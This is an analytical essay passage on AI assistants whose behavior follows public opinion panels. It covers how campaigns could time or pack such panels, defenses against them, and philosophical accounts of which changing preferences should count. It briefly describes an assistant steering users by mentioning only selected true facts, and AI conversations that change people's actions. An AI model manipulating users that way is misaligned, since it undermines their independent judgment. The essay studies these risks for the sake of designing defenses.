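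AI can also change what people do without changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that most improved people's opinion of a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while behavior changed mainly among those who already did. A system that learns from behavior could therefore record a large rise in support even though few people had changed their minds.

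These figures do not directly predict the effect of an ordinary assistant. The researchers told the models to persuade and paid people to talk to them, whereas most conversations with an assistant are about something else. But a user may talk to an assistant every day for years, and all users hear from the same few models. If a tenth of the public had one conversation with the average effect of 9.4 points, the public's average opinion would shift by about 0.9 points, in the same direction everywhere.

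A developer could measure its assistant's influence by continuing to give the old answer to a randomly chosen group of users. If everyone later answers the same question, the difference between the two groups' responses estimates how much the new answer changed opinions. The estimate may be too low, because people also discuss the subject and spread the influence to the comparison group.

### Timing a campaign

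People who care about the assistant's behavior can try to influence the measurement. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) defines manipulation broadly as any action that alters society's combined values to get a result the manipulator prefers. Manipulation can affect whose views count, how a system measures those views, or how it combines them. Developers can manipulate the result by asking loaded questions, and outsiders can do so by changing people's values or, in Baum's most extreme example, by killing everyone who disagrees.

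Fast updating also lets a group choose when to influence the assistant. Suppose anyone can join the hourly panel, and in a normal hour 550 people choose A and 450 choose B. A group that wants the assistant to give B on the evening before a related vote needs only 101 extra supporters to answer in the preceding hour. It doesn't need to control the assistant for a whole week, which would take about 17,000 extra answers.

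Under slower rules, a group needs more extra answers to put B ahead for a single hour. The table shows the smallest number needed if the group spreads them out as efficiently as possible.

| Rule | Extra answers needed | Spread over |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest hour | 101 | 1 hour |
| Data discount γ = 0.9 | About 1,430 | 5 hours |
| Data discount γ = 0.99 | About 15,000 | About 2 days |
| Estimate moves at most half a point an hour | 640 | 11 hours |

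A campaign of this kind can work by reminding existing supporters to answer at six o'clock, without changing anyone's mind or using fake accounts. The petition experiments suggest that AI conversations are particularly good at this, because they increased action most among people who already agreed. A group can also publish an alarming story at the right time and rely on the public's reaction. With a fast rule, the story needs to go uncorrected for only an hour or two, and a later correction comes too late to matter. If the panel also displays its results, the false reading may keep influencing people after the campaign ends.

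Some people will interfere just for fun. In the Zurich experiment, Lorenz and colleagues removed four extremely high estimates that participants had apparently entered to see how far the group's average, or their own line on a graph, would move. These people had nothing to gain and gave up a possible payment. A system that averages ratings on an unlimited scale would be vulnerable to this, because in a group of 12 a single entry of one million raises the average by more than 80,000. If the system instead counts choices between two answers, each person has only one vote, as long as nobody can answer twice.

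### Hidden results, random samples and caps

Keeping the running result secret prevents people from copying it and makes it harder for a campaign to tell how many more answers it needs. But the assistant's behavior still reveals which side is ahead, since anyone can ask it the sensitive question. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the count. Lorenz and colleagues point out a similar conflict in democracies, where opinion polls and the media make decisions more transparent but make people's judgments less independent. A compromise is to give auditors the figures immediately and publish them a week later, after correcting any errors, but the public would then learn of a mistake or of misconduct by the developer a week late.

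Inviting a random sample, instead of letting anyone join, makes it much harder to pack the panel. If the assistant has a million users and everyone invited responds, a campaign would have to change the minds of more than 50,000 people to overturn a 55% majority. But many people ignore invitations, and a campaign can urge its supporters to accept them. If 10% of people normally respond, the minority wins once just over 12% of its supporters do. If 80% normally respond, 98% of its supporters would have to. Random invitations therefore protect the panel only if the developer also pays people or otherwise gets most of them to answer, which costs money and takes longer than an hour.

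The developer can also measure at random times. Suppose it uses the answers from one secretly chosen hour each day to set the assistant's behavior for the next 24 hours. A one-hour campaign then has a one-in-24 chance of coinciding with the measurement, which is too low for a group with a deadline to rely on. However, measurements could be almost two days apart, and the assistant could miss a real change for that long. A six-hour news story would have a three-in-four chance of being missed and a one-in-four chance of determining the answer for a whole day. Using several random hours a day would make such accidents less likely, but it would also give a campaign more chances to coincide with a measurement.

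A cap limits how far the estimate can move in an hour, no matter how many people answer. With a cap of half a point, even a million extra answers in one hour would lower A only from 55% to 54.5%, and the six-hour story would lower it to 52%. The cap doesn't protect against a slow, sustained effort, though. As the table shows, 640 extra answers spread over 11 hours would be enough, fewer than under a data discount of 0.9.

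Caps also delay updates when speed matters most. If people learned that the detailed answer was dangerous and support for A fell to 20%, the capped estimate would take 11 hours to drop below half, while the discounted estimate would take two. A developer could suspend the cap in emergencies, but then a campaign would try to make its cause look like an emergency.

| Defense | Main protection | What it costs |
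|---|---|---|
| Hidden results | People can't copy the latest figure | The public cannot check the count at the time |
| Random respondents | A group can't simply send its supporters | Payment and time to get most people to answer |
| Random times | A group can't choose the hour | Real changes may go unnoticed for a day or two |
| Cap on hourly change | A sudden flood has little effect | The response to a real danger is slow |

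Random invitations with a high response rate seem the best starting point, because they protect against both organized campaigns and ordinary changes in who responds. Publishing the results after a delay adds protection with few drawbacks. A cap is more useful as a backup if the sampling fails than as the main defense.

None of these measures helps if the assistant has already changed the opinions of the people in the sample. They also don't determine which attempts to influence the panel are illegitimate. The data look the same whether a patients' group reminds its members to answer or a company reminds its employees. Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include teaching ethics, which he considers a good form of it. He argues that developers need a separate standard to distinguish good influence from bad, and that they can't derive it from society's combined values, because those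 values depend on which influences the developer has allowed.

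## Which moment's preferences should count

When people's preferences change, even if nobody has tried to influence them, a developer has to decide which ones to follow. The options include their latest preferences, an average over time, their considered judgment, only what they want nearly all the time, and their stated wishes about how an assistant should treat their changes of mind.

### Three cases

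The five give the same result when opinion is stable, so comparing them requires cases where it changes. In the first case, the hourly panel's support for the detailed answer (A) falls from 55% to 41% over six hours because of a false report, then recovers when the newspaper retracts it. In the second, the report is true, A is dangerous, and support stays at 41%. We assume that the whole drop is a real change of opinion in both cases.

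The third case is a slow moral change. The assistant helps people with a practice that most of them accept, such as keeping a certain animal in cages. At first only 10% think the assistant should refuse. That share grows by four percentage points a year and reaches half after ten years. Later generations find it hard to believe that anyone accepted the practice.

The table uses a 30-day period for the panel and a ten-year period for the moral change, and counts 95% of the period as "nearly all times". For the last row, suppose people have said that the assistant should wait a day before following a new majority, unless investigators confirm the reason for the change sooner.

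| What the assistant follows | False report | Real danger | Slow moral change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest preference | Gives B for six hours | Switches to B at once | Refuses from year 10 |
| Average over time | Keeps A | Switches to B after almost 11 days | Refuses from year 15 |
| Considered judgment | Keeps A, if people would see that the report is false | Switches to B, if people would see that it is true | Might refuse from the start |
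| What holds at nearly all times | Keeps A | Has no answer from day 1.5 to day 28.5 | Has no answer from year 10.5 to year 19.5 |
| What people say about their own changes | Keeps A | Switches to B on confirmation, or after a day | Refuses a day after year 10 |

### The latest preference

A person can only decide what to do from the point of view she has when deciding. Parfit (1984) builds on this in *Reasons and Persons*, where he compares the common view that reason requires people to pursue their own long-term interest with the Present-aim Theory, on which a person's reasons depend on what she wants or values when she acts. Under the self-interest view, she may favor herself over other people but may not favor the present over other times. Parfit objects that "I" and "now" work in the same way. If she may ask why she should give up her own happiness for someone else's, she may also ask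 why she should give up what she cares about now for what she will care about later.

Old wishes often seem to stop counting. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper attributes to Parfit the thesis that we have no reason to fulfill desires we no longer care about, but doubts Parfit's argument for it.

The hard case is the panic, and Parfit's argument gives less support to following the panel's preferences during it than it may seem to. The critical version of the Present-aim Theory counts only present desires that are not irrational, and Parfit states it for someone who knows the facts and is thinking clearly, whereas the panel's members believe something false. The theory is also about a person acting for herself. By Parfit's own analogy between persons and moments, it is odd for a developer who counts everyone equally to favor one moment.

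A more practical argument for following people's latest answers still holds despite these objections. Those answers usually reflect everything people have learned so far, and a developer who follows them does not have to judge anyone's state of mind. In the case of the real danger, following them is the only one of the five options that requires neither waiting nor investigation.

### An average over time

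The philosopher Richard Pettigrew made the best-known case for averaging in his 2019 book, *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that he wrote the book after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His values before adopting might favor staying child-free, while his values as a parent might favor having adopted. He therefore proposed treating himself as a collective of past, present and future selves. His present self decides for all of them, much as a government acts for citizens who disagree.

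Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives numbers. Suppose someone values a child-free life at 12 and life as a parent at 8, but would value life as a parent at 128 after adopting. If she gives her present self three times the weight of her future self, adopting is worth

0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38,

which beats 12. In a second example, she values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. As a parent she would value those lives at only 12 and 8. Adopting is then worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, less than 120, so she should stay child-free even though she would prefer parenthood both before and after.

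On Pettigrew's account, every self deserves some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices, or a future self who will bear most of the consequences, may deserve more. Beyond that, people may set the weights themselves, though Pettigrew admits that many never have. A developer who averages their preferences would have to choose the weights for them.

The average responds to the real danger almost 11 days late. Pettigrew avoids this delay by averaging only values and using the person's current beliefs. If people's values are steady and only their belief about A has changed, the assistant can switch at once. But each choice on the panel combines a belief with a value, so a discounted average of the choices keeps the old beliefs along with the old values. To average only the values, the developer would have to ask people about their beliefs and values separately.

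If an average counts intensity, an assistant could also justify changing people by making them enthusiastic enough about their new values, unless someone ruled those values abhorrent. Carroll and colleagues' Bob values his first conspiracy theory at −100. With Pettigrew's weights, the average would be −50 if the converted Bob valued it at 100, but 25 if he valued it at 400. Someone would also have to decide when the exception for abhorrent values applies, and people can disagree about this. In the slow moral change, 10% of people think the majority's values are abhorrent.

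### The considered judgment

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes but mistakenly asks for the empty one. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, and proposes that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where those extrapolated wishes largely agree.

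He suggests three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, such as when someone would reject the banana if given it and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The greater any of these is, the less the AI should act on the extrapolation, and it should be much slower to act on a "yes" than on a "no". Strength of preference counts as well as numbers, so a clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

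No other candidate aims to get all three cases right. People who knew the report was false would keep A, people who knew the danger was real would drop it, and people who had thought longer about the caged animals might refuse to help from the first year. Yudkowsky wants this kind of foresight because people may one day see our customs the way we now see slavery. He also asks whether the America of 1800 should have had a veto over the America of 2000, when even most abolitionists at the time would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

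The hard case is the same moral change seen from the first year, when the assistant would be refusing 90% of its users because of a prediction that they would come to agree. Some of them will have heard the arguments and rejected them. Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition. He allows a superintelligence more room to make such a claim, but in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* he reserves the proposal for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI to complicated targets. Developers without that confidence should stay closer to people's current preferences, for example by using what real people conclude after a weekend of deliberation.

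Some changes may be impossible to extrapolate even with perfect information. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about. Her main example is having a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* lists several replies, including that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling knows something about parenthood, and that someone who has eaten green and red grapes can sensibly guess what a yellow one is like. These replies work for experiences that resemble earlier ones, but less well for gaining a new sense.

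The encyclopedia lists religious and ideological conversion as possible examples. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, argue that such experiences limit collective as well as individual planning. A population at the start of a moral change may face this limit, because what it would think "if fully informed" might depend on experiences nobody has had yet. If so, the extrapolation has a large spread and, under Yudkowsky's rule, the AI should leave the options open.

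### What holds at nearly all times

If no moment's preferences outrank another's, the safest decisions are the ones people support at every moment. A developer could look for preferences that people hold both when calm and when alarmed, such as not wanting the assistant to lie to them, and base permanent rules on those. The six-hour panic takes up less than 1% of a month and cannot overturn such a rule.

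When the danger is real, requiring long agreement delays the switch from A to B. After a day and a half, A no longer has support throughout nearly all of the last 30 days, and B does not reach that level for another 27 days. In between, the assistant follows whatever default the developer has chosen, as Carroll and colleagues' cautious criterion falls back on inaction. Long agreement is also weak evidence on moral questions, because a majority can accept a bad practice for centuries.

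In Pettigrew's second example, an unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after having a child, yet it is still the worse choice for her. Her ranking doesn't show this because it leaves out how much she values each life. A record of which answer people chose in each hour also leaves out how much they valued each answer.

### What people say about their own changes

A developer can also ask people how the assistant should treat their changes of mind. Someone who knows that frightening stories upset her for an evening can tell the assistant to wait until morning before acting on a change of mind. She can use what she knows about herself, so nobody else has to classify her reaction.

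*Constructive Alignment* gives the name meta-preferences to limits on how an AI system may change a person. It divides preferences into four layers, which are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and proposes among other things that a system keep the layers from pulling against each other:

total disagreement between layers over time ≤ tolerance.

The paper's limit on later regret is another meta-preference. The paper offers these meta-preferences as a sketch to develop, and someone would still have to set the tolerances. They also reflect the designers' ideas about good change, which may differ from what users would ask for.

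Evidence about what users ask for is limited. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that pushes a position and tries to influence users, making this the most disliked trait. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others feared bias but disagreed about its direction. The other 82% did not necessarily approve of such influence.

But instructions about change can also change. Parfit describes a young Russian with socialist ideals who will inherit large estates and fears that he will grow more conservative. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. Years later he asks, and she must choose between his earlier wishes and his later ones. Similarly, the first-year majority in the moral case could instruct the assistant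 never to stop helping with the cages.

Pettigrew faces a version of this problem, since the weights that people give their past and future selves also shift. He replies that someone who chooses for others must take their values into account but need not adopt the weights they would use in her place. That stops the regress, but it lets the present self set the weights, so the latest preference still determines how much each self counts.

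### The argument for discounting momentary reactions

Every candidate except the first usually gives a six-hour reaction less influence than it would have if the assistant simply followed the latest figures. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Preferences have authority because they express what people value.
2. Momentary reactions express what people value less well than settled preferences do.
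3. A designer can tell which reactions are momentary.
4. Therefore momentary reactions should count for less.

One objection to the first premise is that preferences get their authority instead from people's right to a say in what governs them. On this view, a panicked answer has the same standing as a calm one, just as an election does not weight ballots by how long each voter thought. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives, from legitimacy, which depends on whether the people under its power regard that power as rightful. A system could therefore improve outcomes and still lack legitimacy.

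The reply to the entitlement argument is that equal standing does not require hourly elections. Democracies count every ballot equally, but they also fix election dates in advance and make some laws harder to change than others. The argument therefore rules out only some ways of discounting answers. It permits delaying everybody's answers by a day, because nobody gets less of a say than anyone else, but it doesn't permit dropping the answers of people who seem upset.

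In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues accept much of the first premise but draw a more radical conclusion. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are only information about what matters, and designers should aim at what matters instead. An assistant should therefore follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and let the user's values develop without manipulating them.

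They argue that RLHF already works this way in part, because developers ask annotators whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they want it. These judgments can differ. Most users might enjoy an assistant that writes copyrighted stories, for example, and still agree that copyright holders should be able to refuse permission.

This removes some of the trouble with panic, since a good assistant doesn't change its standards whenever users are alarmed. But people's views of what makes a good assistant also change. In the first year of the moral change, 90% would say that a good assistant helps with the cages. Whoever negotiates the standards must still choose when to do so, though less often and with more discussion.

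The second premise is true at most on average. Someone who reads about a real victim may feel for the first time what she has always said she believed, and she may have given her calm answer the week before without paying attention. The premise fits reactions caused by fatigue or false alarms better. Its defenders can reply that they would still give short reactions some weight, only less, and Yudkowsky also says that the whim of the present moment counts for something. Even so, a designer who discounts every short reaction will sometimes discount the best judgment people have made.

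The third premise is the weakest, because a passing drop and a lasting one look the same at first, and how long a reaction lasts does not show whether it was justified. Keswani and colleagues point out that the right technique depends on why answers changed. Giving newer answers more weight suits a legitimate change, while methods that resist noise suit random variation.

### Who decides which opinions are real

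The democratic objection concerns power more than accuracy. A designer who may discount momentary reactions gains the power to decide which opinions are real. Suppose support for A is 55% in half of all hours and 45% in the other half, so that neither answer leads overall. A developer who prefers A describes the low hours as passing alarm and gives them half the weight. The result is

(55 + 0.5 × 45) / 1.5 = 51.7%,

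and A wins. Nobody has deleted an answer, and each individual description may sound plausible.

Better prediction would not remove the objection. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that even if an AI could foresee every response to its actions, consequential decisions must still be open to challenge through recognized procedures. Those procedures let the people affected add information that only they have, dispute the outcome and demand reasons, none of which they can do if the AI only forecasts what they would say.

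A defender of discounting can answer that every alternative gives power to someone. An assistant that follows each hour's majority gives power to whoever can move opinion fastest, such as a newspaper or an organized campaign. This is a good reason not to treat the latest figures as neutral, but it does not justify leaving the developer free to interpret them. If the developer announces a fixed delay in advance and applies it equally to A and B, no one has to judge whether an opinion is real. But the delay also slows the response to real dangers, so the rule needs exceptions, and someone must again interpret opinion to decide when they apply. The developer could leave those decisions to outsiders who publish their reasons.

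With those limits, a designer may still make new majorities wait, provided the rules do not depend on which side gains. This conclusion is weaker than the original one.

### Tests for legitimate change

*The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on AI alignment, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Both halves require a way to tell the two apart. Four tests are common. A change is legitimate if it comes from new and true information, if it survives reflection, if nobody manipulated the person, or if the person endorses it afterward. Each is plausible, but they often disagree:

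| Change | True information | Reflection | No manipulation | Later endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panic over an honest reporting error | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Coming to love the life of a parent | Partly passes | Unclear | Passes | Passes |
| Being persuaded by true but one-sided stories | Passes | May pass | Fails | May pass |
| Ceasing to want what one cannot have | Fails | May pass | Passes | May pass |

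The third row matters most for AI, because an assistant can choose which facts to mention. If it tells users only about people whom detailed answers have harmed, it steers them, even if everything it says is true and they are glad to know it. The last row describes preferences that adapt to poor conditions. A person may stop wanting an education because she has no chance of getting one, even if nobody has manipulated her, and she may say she is content.

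Later endorsement fails most clearly when it is the only test of a choice. Pettigrew adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman about a woman who has a virus and wants to become pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, her child will not face this risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she did not wait. Her gladness will be real, but it gives her no good reason to conceive now.

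The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had proposed a similar test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. A nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, concede that the test gives no unique answer when a choice transforms the chooser, because people might be happy either way. Pettigrew would apply the test both before and after the nudge, each time using the person's weighted average over all her selves. This handles the case of the unhappy parent, but the weights are still uncertain.

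Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a gap in the first two tests. A person may drift into new values, or deliberately adopt a new way of life, without becoming better informed or more rational. Requiring information or reflection would rule out many ordinary changes like these.

All four tests also assume that individuals changed their minds. If opinion on the caged animals shifts only because younger generations replace older ones, the majority can reverse without any persuasion or reflection to examine. A developer would then have to judge the new view by the arguments for it, or accept that the public now consists of different people.

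When the tests conflict, it seems best to enforce the absence of manipulation first. A developer directly controls its system's conduct and can check it without deciding which values are better. The other tests are more useful for flagging changes to re-examine than for judging them.

### Different speeds for different decisions

Pettigrew's separation of beliefs from values suggests that a system could update its factual beliefs immediately and its standing rules slowly. For example, people might adopt a rule that the assistant should give B whenever the chance that A is dangerous exceeds 40%, and review that threshold once a year. Independent investigators would estimate the chance and could revise it within the hour.

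The panel normally puts the probability of danger at 20%, and the assistant gives A. When the report appears, the panel raises its estimate to 50%, and the assistant switches to B. If the newspaper retracts the report, the estimate returns to 20% and the assistant goes back to A. If the danger proves real, the estimate rises further and the assistant keeps giving B. The assistant still gives B for six hours after a false report, but people can inspect the reason, and nobody has to decide whether the panel's alarm was sincere.

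Using two speeds works less well for the slow moral change. Once the new view has a majority, a yearly review delays its adoption by at most a year, which is short compared with the ten years the change takes. Before then, neither speed helps the minority, who need a way to put their argument to everyone else. For instance, 5% of users could have the right to require a public deliberation on a standing rule. Yudkowsky's idea that a strong minority view can offset a weak majority one could also help, although measuring strength would reward people for exaggerating.

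His preference for hearing "no" faster than "yes" suggests that the assistant should be quick to stop doing something and slow to start. This works when stopping is harmless. On the panel's question, B could harm a user who urgently needs the details, even though it looks like the cautious answer. The speed of a decision should therefore depend more on how easily people can undo it than on whether it sounds restrictive.

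Somebody must also decide which questions are about facts and which are about values, and many are about both. Whether an answer is harmful, for example, depends partly on facts, such as how many people were injured after following it, and partly on a value judgment about how many injuries are acceptable for the sake of everyone the answer helps. A developer can call the whole question factual to get a quick change, or a matter of principle to avoid one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a majority of annotators may fail to notice harms that mainly affect other people, and suggest that those most affected should sometimes have more influence over such judgments.

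Three rules would limit the sorter's power. The developer could publish the list of fast questions before any dispute arises and treat everything else as slow. Each fast change could lapse after 30 days unless the slow procedure confirms it. People outside the company could hear challenges to the sorting. The developer would still write the first list, and Yudkowsky accepts that choosing to hand decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He advises avoiding irreversible steps at such starting points, so the list and the procedure for changing it should be open to revision.
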